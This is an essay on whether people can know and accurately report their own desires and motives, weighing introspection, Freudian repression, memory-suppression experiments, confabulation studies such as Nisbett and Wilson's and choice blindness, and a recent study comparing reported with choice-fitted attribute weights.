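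Lawlor's method also requires Ana to recognise dread when she feels it. Jäger (2009) argues in *Affective Ignorance* that people are often ignorant of their own emotions. He borrows a story about O'Reilly, who is so absorbed in an argument about a university syllabus that he doesn't realise he is becoming very angry with a colleague. O'Reilly finds out later, when the colleague says there was no need to get so heated and he overhears someone else wondering why he got so angry. Jäger thinks O'Reilly is right to trust their judgement over his own.

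Jäger also cites an experiment in which people worked for three hours in a simulated office, some with low-level noise and some without. Those who heard the noise showed more physiological and behavioural signs of stress than the others, but did not report feeling more worried, tense or unhappy. Jäger infers that they had adapted to the stress and failed to notice it. But they may have been under physical strain without being upset. Jäger argues that anyone who refuses to call such states emotions must say what else they are, but "physical strain" seems a good enough answer here.

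Some people shrug when asked whether they are happy or jealous. He argues that if we generally trust what people say about their feelings, we should also trust them when they say they cannot tell.

If Ana was anxious for years but thought she was tired, she had evidence of her wish all along and misread it. That would help explain why she took so long to recognise the wish. But she could equally be misreading her feelings now, and mistaking ordinary tiredness for dread.

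### Reading oneself like another person

O'Reilly learned about his anger from people who had watched him. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that, in principle, people find out about themselves in the same ways they find out about others. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, especially when they have few clear inner cues.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the philosopher Peter Carruthers as Ryle's heir in its review of his book *The Opacity of Mind*. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers argued that we know our own attitudes by applying to ourselves the ability we use to understand other people. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he argued that a single "mindreading" faculty gives us all our knowledge of beliefs and desires, both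 our own and other people's.

On this theory, Ana's wish affects what she does, feels, pictures and says to herself. She interprets these effects with the same faculty she uses to understand her husband, drawing on her circumstances and her general beliefs about people, and comes to believe that she wants to leave. According to *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014), Carruthers takes this process to be swift and unconscious, which would explain why people think they observe their desires directly. Lawlor regards inference as one of several ways of knowing what one wants, but Carruthers holds that even Jim has to interpret himself to know that he wants tea.

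Carruthers's theory is simple, since it relies on a faculty people already need for understanding others. It would also explain confabulation, because people would produce true and false accounts of themselves by the same process and could not feel the difference. The theory also fits alexithymia, a condition Jäger describes in which people have trouble identifying their own feelings. In a survey of 380 people, those with higher alexithymia scores were also worse at recognising emotions in stories and photographs. If they only had a faulty inner sense, we would expect them to understand other people normally. But this is only a correlation, and a general difficulty with processing emotion could also produce it.

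Jim's case is harder for Carruthers to explain, since Jim has done nothing to reveal that he wants tea. Carruthers can reply that Jim has evidence nobody else can see, such as a dry mouth, an image of a mug, or the words "time for tea" in his head. Carruthers allows that people are aware of their sensations and images without interpreting them. But then people must have some such cue whenever they know what they want, and Jim might insist that he simply knew without one.

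If Carruthers is right, Ana has no privileged access to her desires. She still has more evidence about them than her husband does, including daydreams she never told him about. When a mechanic who has driven your car says the gearbox is failing, her word is evidence, even though anyone else who had driven it and understood gearboxes could tell you the same. Ana's report is evidence in the same way, because it comes from someone who has much more information than the hearer and thinks the wish is there.

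The value of Ana's conclusion about her motive depends on what she used to reach it. If she reasoned only from facts the hearer already knew, he learns little from it. If she drew on her memories of fifteen years of Sunday evenings that he never saw, he may learn a lot. He should also ask how well she understands people in general, and whether she has an interest in the conclusion, as a mechanic who sells repairs does and as Ana does when she has a resignation to explain. Interpreting her own behaviour can reveal a desire she disowns, since she doesn't have to approve of what she finds. But if her ideas about people are wrong, she can also attribute to herself a desire she doesn't have.

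### Kant on hidden motives

Even if Ana knows what she wanted, she may not know which desire moved her. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers someone who has done a good deed and, after the strictest self-examination, finds no motive except duty. He writes that this person still cannot rule out a secret impulse of self-love as the real cause, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

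Kant nevertheless thought that people have a duty to find out whether their motives are pure. Hubacher Haerle notes that Kant also held that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so people could not have this duty if motives were unknowable. Hubacher Haerle's own standard requires a belief that identifies a real cause and is not correct merely by luck. This is easier to meet than certainty that no hidden impulse was at work. But Kant's doubt still applies, because a person may sincerely believe in a noble motive that contributed nothing.

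Ana first said she stayed in the law because she loved the work, and now says it was because she feared her father's judgement. Fear is the less flattering motive, so Kant's suspicion gives her some reason to prefer the new account. But fear of her father may still be more flattering than love of money, and she can't rule out money as a motive just because she doesn't find it by introspection. Hubacher Haerle recommends talking to friends as well as introspecting. A friend might remember that Ana once turned down a more appealing job because it paid less.

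## Can someone report a desire that was repressed?

A person isn't aware of a desire while it is repressed, so she can't report it by introspection. Once she becomes aware of it, it is no longer repressed. So Ana could never have learned by introspection that "I have a repressed wish to leave the law" was true of her. She could have said it because a therapist told her, but then the evidence would have been the therapist's.

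Ana's present claim is coherent despite the puzzle. A man who wakes at seven can say that he was asleep at three, although he could not have said so at three. He works it out from the clock and the gap in his memory of the night. Her claim about herself at thirty-two has the same form, but repression, unlike sleep, is neither common nor easy to recognise afterwards.

Through introspection, she can recall only traces from the time, such as unexplained anxiety before her father's visits or a habit of changing the subject when colleagues talked about quitting. She judges only later that a wish to leave caused them. To support that judgement, she needs some reason to think that people can repress desires and that repressed desires leave traces like these.

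### Freud's mechanism

*The unified theory of repression* (Erdelyi, 2006) describes a case that Freud published in 1892–93, before he developed psychoanalysis. A woman was having trouble breast-feeding her baby. Freud thought that she both wanted and did not want to feed the child. Admitting the reluctance would have hurt her, so she inhibited it and lost awareness of it. But the reluctance survived as what Freud called a "counter-will", and she was astonished that she was determined to feed the baby but could not.

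Freud's general account has the same steps. Someone has a wish that conflicts with what she expects of herself. Awareness of the wish would be painful, so her mind forces it out of consciousness. The wish persists and tends to return, so her mind has to keep repressing it. The wish also produces effects that she cannot explain, such as symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. An analyst infers the wish from these effects and helps her become aware of it.

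On this account, the mother could not have reported her reluctance, so Freud had to infer it from her difficulty in feeding. That difficulty can also have purely physical causes.

When someone deliberately pushes a thought away, psychologists usually call it suppression rather than repression. Erdelyi blames this distinction on Freud's daughter Anna, who introduced it in 1936, and argues that Freud himself used the two words interchangeably. Krickel (2024), in *A psychological “how-possibly” model of repression*, keeps the distinction but allows that one process may turn into the other. The distinction matters here because it affects what a person can remember. Erdelyi describes B., a young man who could not bear to attend his brother's funeral and for years let acquaintances believe that his brother was alive. B. told his therapist that he avoided knowing anything about the death. He could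 report the avoidance because he knew he was doing it, whereas Ana says that she did not know.

Most public argument about repression has been about memories, especially those of adults who come to believe during therapy that they were abused as children. In *“Repressed Memory” Makes No Sense*, De Brigard objects that the studies presented as evidence of repressed memories were poorly designed or could not rule out that therapy had created the memories. Experimenters have shown that people can acquire false memories.

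This evidence does not settle whether people repress desires. Krickel points out that repression is meant to act on wishes and feelings more than on traumatic memories. A memory is also about an event, which a court can sometimes check against a witness or a medical record, while someone can still have a desire after forgetting every time she thought about it. So even if nobody ever repressed the memory of a trauma, people might still hide desires from themselves. However, if a therapist's questions can give someone a false memory of abuse, they can also give Ana a false memory of dreading Sundays, and her case depends on memories like that one.

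### What a cure can show

Freud had an argument for trusting what analysts infer. In a 1917 lecture, he said that patients resolve their conflicts only if the ideas the analyst gives them "tally" with what is real in them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named this the tally argument in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) and spelled out its premises: only a correct insight into the unconscious cause of a neurosis can cure it, only psychoanalysis can give a patient that insight, and psychoanalysis does cure patients. If these premises are true, the interpretations that analysts give their patients must be largely correct.

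If the premises were true, a false interpretation could not cure anyone, so a single cure would prove the interpretation right. But Grünbaum replied that people also recover from neuroses without any treatment, and in therapies that explain their troubles differently. Some improve because they expect to, as people do with a placebo. An analyst's suggestion can also persuade a patient to accept an interpretation, and the patient may feel better simply because she now has an explanation and somebody who listens.

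Suppose that 60% of patients improve after a correct interpretation and 50% improve after a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so a patient's improvement would be evidence as weak as Ana's report was when a therapist had suggested the wish. To find the real percentages, someone would have to compare patients given correct interpretations with patients given wrong ones, and nobody can tell which interpretations were correct without already knowing what the patients repressed.

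People normally recognise something by matching it with an earlier experience of it, as when they recognise a face. This is a problem for a patient who says that she doesn't need the cure as evidence because she recognised the wish as soon as the therapist named it. If Ana was never aware of the wish, she has no earlier experience of it to match. She can only recognise that the therapist's interpretation fits what she remembers of those years. That fit is some evidence for the wish, but exhaustion might fit her memories just as well.

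Her sense of recognition would be worth more if it led her to something she could check and the therapist didn't know. Suppose it reminded her that she had once filled in an application for a teaching course, and she then found the form in a drawer. The form would be good evidence, and the feeling would have been useful because it helped her find it.

Clinicians sometimes infer a desire from a patient's denials. Erdelyi describes N., a man with delusions who detested homosexuals and believed that government agents were trying to make him submit to Richard Nixon. N. wore a metal hat to block the messages and had a tailor sew up the slits in his jackets. Erdelyi finds N.'s own homosexual desire "transparent", though he expects that N. would violently deny it, and he admits that there is no effective way to settle whether N. was ever aware of it. Erdelyi may be right, but delusions of persecution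 can have a sexual theme for other reasons, and N.'s denial cannot be evidence of the desire if an admission would also have been taken as evidence of it.

### How to hide a wish from oneself

Jean-Paul Sartre objected that Freud's account of repression makes no sense. To keep a wish out of consciousness, something in the mind has to recognise it as one to keep out, and Sartre thought that whatever recognised the wish would have to be conscious of it. Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, replies that psychologists of all schools now accept that the mind can process information without awareness. He argues that we need something like Freud's divided mind to explain the everyday fact that people deceive themselves.

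In one of Lockie's examples, Joe thinks of himself as straight but has sex with men. He dwells on his wedding and his reputation in his military unit, and whenever he starts to remember sex with a man, his attention shifts. Lockie asks why. If nothing in Joe has registered what those memories mean, he is only making a mistake, like a stroke patient who fails to notice things on one side. If his attention shifts because of what they mean, then part of his mind has already understood them and is keeping the rest from finding out.

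The philosopher Alfred Mele has a simpler explanation for some cases. Beth, whose father has recently died, believes that he loved her more than he loved her brothers. She returns to memories of playing alone with him because they comfort her, and avoids memories of him playing with her brothers because they hurt. When she later asks herself whom he loved best, most of what comes to mind suggests that it was her, so she can hold this belief without any part of her knowing the truth.

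Lockie accepts this explanation for Beth, but not for another of Mele's examples. Sam's wife often works late, and someone has seen her in a bar with another man. Lockie argues that her working late wouldn't be painful to Sam unless he had already taken it as a sign of an affair, so a part of him must have drawn the conclusion that the rest of him avoids. But a suspicion would be painful enough, and Sam could have had one consciously for a moment before he turned to something else.

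Krickel's model of repression also begins with a moment of awareness. Her example is a woman who is attracted to her best friend's partner, but we can apply the steps to Ana. Suppose that at twenty-eight Ana hears that a friend has resigned, longs to do the same, and thinks "I want that". She also wants to be a daughter who has no such longing, so she feels ashamed. The shame is unpleasant, and without deciding to, she turns her attention to a brief due on Friday. She stops thinking about the longing, and the shame stops too.

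The same thing happens each time someone resigns. Eventually the shift of attention becomes a habit, and the longing triggers it before she thinks about wanting to leave. She still feels the longing and the shame, but she can no longer attend to them long enough to identify them. If someone asks why she seems upset, she says she is tired.

This sequence avoids Sartre's puzzle because Ana is aware of the longing at first and unaware of it later. It also weakens Lockie's argument, because although Ana's attention moves because this spares her shame, no part of her mind has to keep working out what the longing means once the habit has formed.

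Krickel says she is describing only how repression could work. Psychologists know that people turn away from unpleasant things on impulse and that shifts of attention can become automatic, as they do in reading. But to her knowledge nobody has investigated whether a feeling can come to trigger such a shift directly, as her fifth step requires. Her model is therefore a reason to think that Ana's claim could be true, but only weak evidence that it is.

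If repression works this way, Ana once knew that she wanted to leave, so we should look for evidence from that time. A diary entry from when she was twenty-eight saying "today I wanted to walk out", followed by years in which she wrote only about being tired, would support her claim far better than her present conviction does. If she insists that she was never aware of the wish, some other mechanism must explain why.

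### Forgetting on instruction

Erdelyi thinks scientists already have plenty of evidence for repression. He uses the word for any process that makes something less accessible to consciousness, whether or not it is deliberate or self-protective. If repression includes suppression, he writes, then "everybody believes in repression". But by that definition, B. repressed his brother's death knowingly. Sceptics can accept everything about B. and still doubt that Ana hid a wish without knowing it.

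Erdelyi's evidence about memory is more useful. People who stop thinking about something gradually forget it, but they can recover some of what they forgot. In one of his experiments, people tried repeatedly over a week to recall a set of pictures, and their recall improved by more than 50%. He also tested a nine-year-old girl's memory of a story. After a six-month break, her correct recall had more than tripled, but her false recall had grown even more. When Erdelyi corrected for the false recall, the improvement was about 75%.

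Erdelyi could separate the girl's true recall from the false because he had the original story to check it against. He grants that this is difficult and perhaps impossible in a clinic, where nobody has a record of the original event. If Ana spends months in therapy trying to remember how she felt at thirty-two, she may recover real memories of dread and invent others.

Since 2001, psychologists have also studied deliberate forgetting with the think/no-think task. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Participants learn several dozen pairs of words. They then see the first word of most pairs again and must either recall its partner or keep it out of mind. The remaining pairs are left out of this phase to measure how much people forget without suppression. In a surprise test at the end, participants do worse on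 the partners they suppressed than on those from the omitted pairs, even when they are paid for each correct answer. Some tests use a new cue, such as "insect – r…?" for "roach", to check whether suppression has made the word itself harder to recall or only weakened its link with the original cue.

The effect of suppression on recall is small. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, participants recalled 89.7% of the items they had suppressed and 95% of the comparison items. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, participants recalled 93% of the unpleasant scenes they had suppressed and 99% of the others, and gave slightly fewer details about the suppressed scenes. Participants in both studies still remembered about nine in ten of the things they had suppressed, so they did not do what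 Ana says she did.

Researchers disagree about how reliably suppressing a memory makes people forget it. De Brigard calls the effect small, unstable and hard to replicate, and says nobody has shown that the forgetting lasts long after people leave the laboratory. But Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, combined 500 results from 120 studies and found that suppression lowered recall by about 6 percentage points on average. The reduction was larger for memories from people's own lives and for worries about the future than for words or images. However, the results varied a great deal between studies, and the paper is a preprint co-written by Michael Anderson, who helped invent the task. Niczyporuk lists several failed attempts to find the effect in healthy people, but judges that it replicates fairly well overall. Several laboratories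 are now running a preregistered joint replication.

The average effect is probably real, then, but it is less clear how much it applies to the people Freud treated. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), which combined 96 results from 25 studies, found the effect in healthy people. According to Niczyporuk, the same analysis found no significant effect in people who had psychological disorders or high scores on related traits. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, people who had experienced more trauma forgot somewhat more than others. In the first experiment, their recall fell from 81% to 70% after they had suppressed a word sixteen times, while the other group's fell from 79% to 74%. Having had painful things to avoid might make people better at suppression, though the groups might also have differed in other ways from the start.

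None of these experiments reproduces what Ana describes. The participants keep a word out of mind because an experimenter asked them to, not because the word threatens them, and they know that they are doing it. Erdelyi treats the mechanism as the same whatever people use it for, but this is a working assumption. Personality tests that classify some people as "repressors" do not help either, because, as he points out, they cannot show that those people repress anything unconsciously.

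The experiments also test memories, but a desire can outlast the memory of it. A hungry man who forgets that he was thinking about lunch is still hungry. Erdelyi himself says that people often repress internal drives that keep returning, and that experimenters cannot control these drives the way they control a list of words.

An older kind of experiment shows another way Ana could go wrong. Participants try not to think about a white bear and signal whenever they think of it. In many studies, they later think about the bear more than people who never had to avoid it. Niczyporuk considers this weak evidence that repressed wishes return. In one analysis of these studies, the effect was reversed in 46% of cases, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies.

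Where the effect does occur, one explanation is that participants notice the bear coming back to mind and infer that they want to think about it. If people reason this way, Ana might keep picturing the letter only because she has been trying not to, and conclude from the images that she wants to resign. Lawlor's method of inferring desires from images can go wrong in the same way.

### Did Ana discover the wish or form it?

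De Brigard thinks the term "repressed memory" is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has repressed memories. He compares it to "black bile", a fluid that ancient physicians blamed for melancholy. We cannot say what would have made those physicians right, because the theory that gave "black bile" its meaning has collapsed. By contrast, if an astronomer wrongly explains a planet's odd orbit by a black hole, we can still say what would have made her right, because we have a good theory of black holes. According to De Brigard, "repressed memory" got its meaning from Freud's theory of 1896, in which some memories have a "traumatic force" that pushes them towards consciousness. That theory has collapsed too, and he argues that no later definition has given the term a meaning.

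Even if he is right about memories, Ana can state her claim without Freud's theory, and we understand each part of the claim well enough to ask whether it is true. But she also cannot cite the theory to support it.

Talvitie (2003), in *Repressed Contents Reconsidered*, raises a different doubt, about whether a repressed desire exists in the mind before the patient becomes conscious of it, since nobody can say where it is or what it is like. He accepts that patients are often unaware of things one would expect them to think or want. But he adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute desires to people in order to explain and predict what they do, much as we say that a chess computer doesn't want to lose its rook. Philosophers call this view instrumentalist because it treats the desire as a useful tool of explanation, whereas a realist thinks the desire existed before the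 patient was conscious of it.

Talvitie imagines a patient who says she has envied her sister since the sister was born but has only now realised it. He thinks she has formed a new thought about her past rather than found an old one. She is like someone watching a film who works out what the main character must be feeling, except that the character is herself. He therefore redefines repression as the lack of a desire or belief that a person should have had, given her needs, her history and her other beliefs and desires.

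This fits the way Ana talks, but it undermines her explanation. If she didn't wish to leave at thirty-two, but only should have, then such a wish cannot have caused her dread. It is also unclear who decides what she should have wanted. Talvitie leaves open whether anyone can define this objectively or whether it depends on the culture. A therapist who believes that nobody could really want to be a lawyer would conclude that every lawyer he treats has repressed a wish to leave.

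For a realist, Ana's wish at thirty-two could have been a set of dispositions, such as a tendency to dread Mondays, to feel relief when a case collapsed, and to put off anything that would tie her to the firm. It need not have been stored in her head like a sentence. Talvitie admits that the same difficulty arises for conscious desires, and few people conclude that those don't exist. Suppose that someone who thought she wanted to leave could have predicted that she would let the partnership deadline pass, while someone who thought she was only tired would have expected her to apply. Then the first person knew something true about her, even if neither could have said where in her brain it was.

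Ana has discovered a desire if she already had those dispositions and has now become aware of them, but she has formed one if she acquired them only after she began to think of herself as someone who wanted to leave. Some cases fall in between. For example, she may have had a dozen separate irritations with her job that became a steady wish to leave only when a therapist gave her a single description for them. "I had wanted to leave for years" would then be an exaggeration, because only the irritations went back that far.

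A hearer can't tell which of these happened from how the wish feels to her or from her resignation. He needs evidence from before anyone, including her, suggested that she wanted to leave, and it has to point to that wish rather than to exhaustion or boredom. Letters to her sister after every annual review asking what teachers earn would be such evidence. If her letters from those years complain only about the hours, he has little reason to think that she wanted to leave rather than just to rest.

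## How accurately do people say why they chose?

Besides claiming a hidden wish, Ana says that fear of her father's judgement kept her in the law. That is a claim about a cause, and nobody can test it by rerunning those fifteen years with a milder father. Experimenters can do something similar on a small scale. They introduce a cause, such as giving people a pill or rearranging stockings, measure how it changes what people do, and then ask them why they did it.

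Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence on how people explain their judgements and choices, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind them. Suppose someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, and he says that he liked the people there. On their view, he reached this answer by asking himself why people generally enjoy parties, and perhaps checking that nobody he strongly disliked was there, rather than by observing what caused his enjoyment. His answer may well be true, because common beliefs about causes are often true, but a stranger could have worked it out too.

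### Pills, stockings and a swinging cord

In a 1966 experiment, Nisbett and Schachter asked people to take a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They first gave some participants a placebo pill and said it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks cause the same symptoms, so the experimenters expected this group to blame the pill for how they felt and tolerate stronger shocks. This group took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

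An interviewer then asked the people who had taken the pill why they had accepted so much shock. Typically, a person answered that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the twelve said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the theory, people typically found it interesting and thought it was probably true of others.

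In another study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

People also credited causes that had no apparent effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions described the baby's messy crib and others didn't. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

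People made both mistakes in an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked them to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped and the real one had not.

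Nisbett and Wilson think people look for causes that seem to fit their effects, including in size. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and cigarettes before bed. A domineering father seems a big enough cause for fifteen years in the wrong career, but a short commute seems too small, so Ana might never think of it, even if it had more to do with why she stayed.

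They accept, however, that a person knows her own history, her sensations and what she is attending to, and that she knows more than observers do about her emotions and plans. So they would accept Ana's "I feel a pull to leave" but question the "because" in "I stayed because I was afraid".

### Could an observer have said the same?

Even accurate explanations might not come from introspection. To test this, Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each of the five factors had affected each judgement. Other women,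 the observers, never saw the file and only estimated how such factors would affect their judgements of somebody.

Nisbett and Bellows measured how closely each set of answers correlated with the actual effects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, 0 means there is no such pattern, and a negative correlation means one tends to rise as the other falls. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. For the other judgements, the readers' reports were nearly useless, with correlations of −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers' guesses were about as bad. The two groups' answers agreed closely on every judgement, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99.

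Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers and observers were using the same popular theories. Everyone knows that good academic results suggest intelligence, so both groups got that right. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

Comparing readers with observers is a good way to look for privileged access, but a tie is hard to interpret. When both groups are right, the readers might be remembering what influenced them while the observers are guessing well. Shared mistakes are better evidence that both groups rely on the same theory, so the other three judgements matter more than the one about intelligence.

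### Objections to the evidence

The experiments show what influenced a group on average, but in the interviews people were asked about themselves individually. In the shock experiment, we don't know which of the twelve people the pill affected. If it affected only the three who said so, those three would have had to take thirteen times the usual current to raise the group's average fourfold, which is hard to believe. But if it affected six people, sevenfold increases would have been enough, and half of those affected would have reported the influence. So we can't conclude that nine of the twelve were wrong about themselves.

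The same problem arises in a study of word associations. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, learning a related pair doubled the frequency of a target word such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. So about half of those who gave a target word after learning the pair would have given it anyway, and a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson partly answered this by estimating how many students each pair had influenced and comparing that with how many reported an influence. Depending on the pair, the number who reported an influence ranged from zero to 244% of the estimate, so the reports did not track the influenced students well, whoever they were.

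Some of the reasons people gave may also have been incomplete rather than false. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until the end. If a woman chose the last pair because it felt softer to her, then "it felt softer" is a real cause of her choice, even though she doesn't know why it felt softer. Ana's old explanation, that she stayed because she loved the work, could also be true but incomplete if she loved the work partly because it pleased her father.

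The reporting is also thin. The shock interviews were unpublished, and Nisbett and Wilson give typical answers rather than a full account of what people said. For other experiments, they rely on letters from two researchers who remembered that their participants had not described the expected process. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This selection is less worrying than it sounds, because most of their predictions about what would influence people failed. Still, errors in situations chosen this way don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

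*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that the results could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected to hear. It also objects to the comparison with observers, because if readers and observers both try to give a sensible-sounding answer, they will agree regardless of what the readers know about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concede that a shopper might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

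In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "processes" they claimed people cannot report. They also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

One reason to distrust the original correlations is that each compares averages for only five details. If we treat those five as a sample of the details that might have influenced the readers, the standard formula for a correlation of 0.14 gives a 95% range from about −0.85 to 0.91, which covers almost everything from terrible to excellent self-knowledge. Averaging also hides differences between people. If the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to half the readers and annoyed the other half, its average effect could be zero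 even if every reader correctly described its effect on her.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than observers, but attribute this to what the experimenters asked them to report. People can report information while they are attending to it, and can remember some of it for a while afterwards. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer. They also have to infer if the researcher waits until the end of a long session and asks "how did you do these tasks?", because they must piece together a general account from whatever they recall. Ericsson and Simon prefer to have people think aloud as they work, or to ask them about a particular episode soon afterwards.

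Delay can't be the whole explanation, since Nisbett and Wilson often asked within seconds or minutes. The point about attention is stronger, because the shoppers were thinking about the stockings, not their position. But it does little to support people's reports of their motives. Ericsson and Simon say that for many activities, people's motives and reasons may not be directly available to them, or available at all.

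They do suggest how a listener might tell memory from inference. If someone merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals, she could be guessing. If she immediately describes particular goals that fit the other evidence about how she solved it, she is less likely to be guessing. By this standard, "I was afraid of what my father would think" is weaker evidence than Ana's recollection that she drafted a resignation letter, imagined showing it to him and deleted it, especially if the deleted draft turns up on her computer.

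### Explaining a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. An experimenter showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. He then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected.

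People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Even including swaps that people later said they had suspected, the researchers estimated that no more than about a quarter were detected. In interviews after the experiment, 84% of people said they would notice such a swap. Many readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A man who had chosen a photo of a dark-haired woman but been handed one of a blonde might say he had picked her because he preferred blondes. The researchers called the failure to notice choice blindness. They later found it among supermarket shoppers, who explained why they preferred a jam while tasting the one they had turned down.

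These explanations were confabulations, at least in that they gave reasons for a choice the person never made. The researchers also compared explanations of real and swapped choices and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. So the fluency and confidence with which someone explains a choice are hardly evidence that the explanation is true.

The experiment does not show that people are wrong about why they make their real choices. If a woman picked a face for its smile and the experimenter handed her that photograph, "I liked her smile" could be right. Nobody scored such explanations for accuracy, because there was no record of what had attracted her. The swap tests whether people remember which of two strangers' faces they preferred a few seconds earlier, and whether they trust the experimenter to hand them the right photograph. Many may have had only a slight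 preference. People might do better with choices they have thought about for longer. For example, nobody could trick Ana into believing that she had left the law at thirty-two.

She could more easily be wrong about what she used to want. In a later experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again, and found that they became more likely to pick a face they had earlier been tricked into thinking they had chosen. Thomas Strandberg, working with Hall and Johansson, secretly altered some of people's answers to a political survey so that they appeared to hold the opposite view. People corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had been asked to argue for the view they supposedly held.

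So the false report became somewhat truer after people defended it. If a therapist tells Ana that she has always wanted to leave, and Ana spends a session explaining why, she may want to leave more afterward than she did before.

If Ana began to want to leave only last year, she might misremember how she felt before, as students did in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. In 1973 Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups, each of which included a well-prepared student secretly working for the experimenters, who argued against the others' view. Most of those who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters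 recalled that they had been opposed all along, and they remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind.

### A hundred choices between homes

To measure how accurately people explain their choices, researchers need to know what actually influenced each person's choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, worked this out from large numbers of choices. They ran five studies, with 1,144 American participants after exclusions. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that described both options by nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue,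 and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. After making their choices, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute.

To see how choices can reveal what someone cares about, take a woman who considers only size and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. She values a flat by multiplying each score by the weight she gives that attribute, and adding the results:

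value = (weight on size × size) + (weight on quiet × quiet)

| Choice | First flat | Second flat | She picks | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size 0.9, quiet 0.2 | size 0.4, quiet 0.8 | the first | size counts more than 1.2 times as much as quiet |
| 2 | size 0.7, quiet 0.3 | size 0.5, quiet 0.9 | the second | size counts less than 3 times as much as quiet |

In the first choice, she gives up 0.6 of quiet to gain 0.5 of size, so size must matter to her more than 1.2 times as much as quiet (0.6/0.5). In the second, she gives up 0.2 of size to gain 0.6 of quiet, so size must matter less than three times as much. Further choices would narrow the range. If she says that she cared about size twice as much as quiet, her report is consistent with her choices, but if she says that quiet mattered more, it is inconsistent with them, even if she is sincere.

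Real people are less consistent, so the researchers assumed only that the more someone values one option over the other, the more likely she is to choose it. A computer searched for the nine weights that best fitted each person's 100 choices. To test the procedure, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose weights they had set, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly. The fitted weights can therefore serve as ground truth, but only to the extent that real people choose as the model assumes. Researchers have since used the same method on language models.

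| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who correctly reported their whole decision rule | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The first row averages each person's own correlation across the nine attributes, which avoids judging individuals by group averages. About half the people choosing homes went by a single attribute, and most of them could say which. Leaving them out lowers the correlations only a little. The results were also similar when the researchers dropped the attributes that people said they had given almost no weight, so the correlations did not come only from people knowing what they had ignored.

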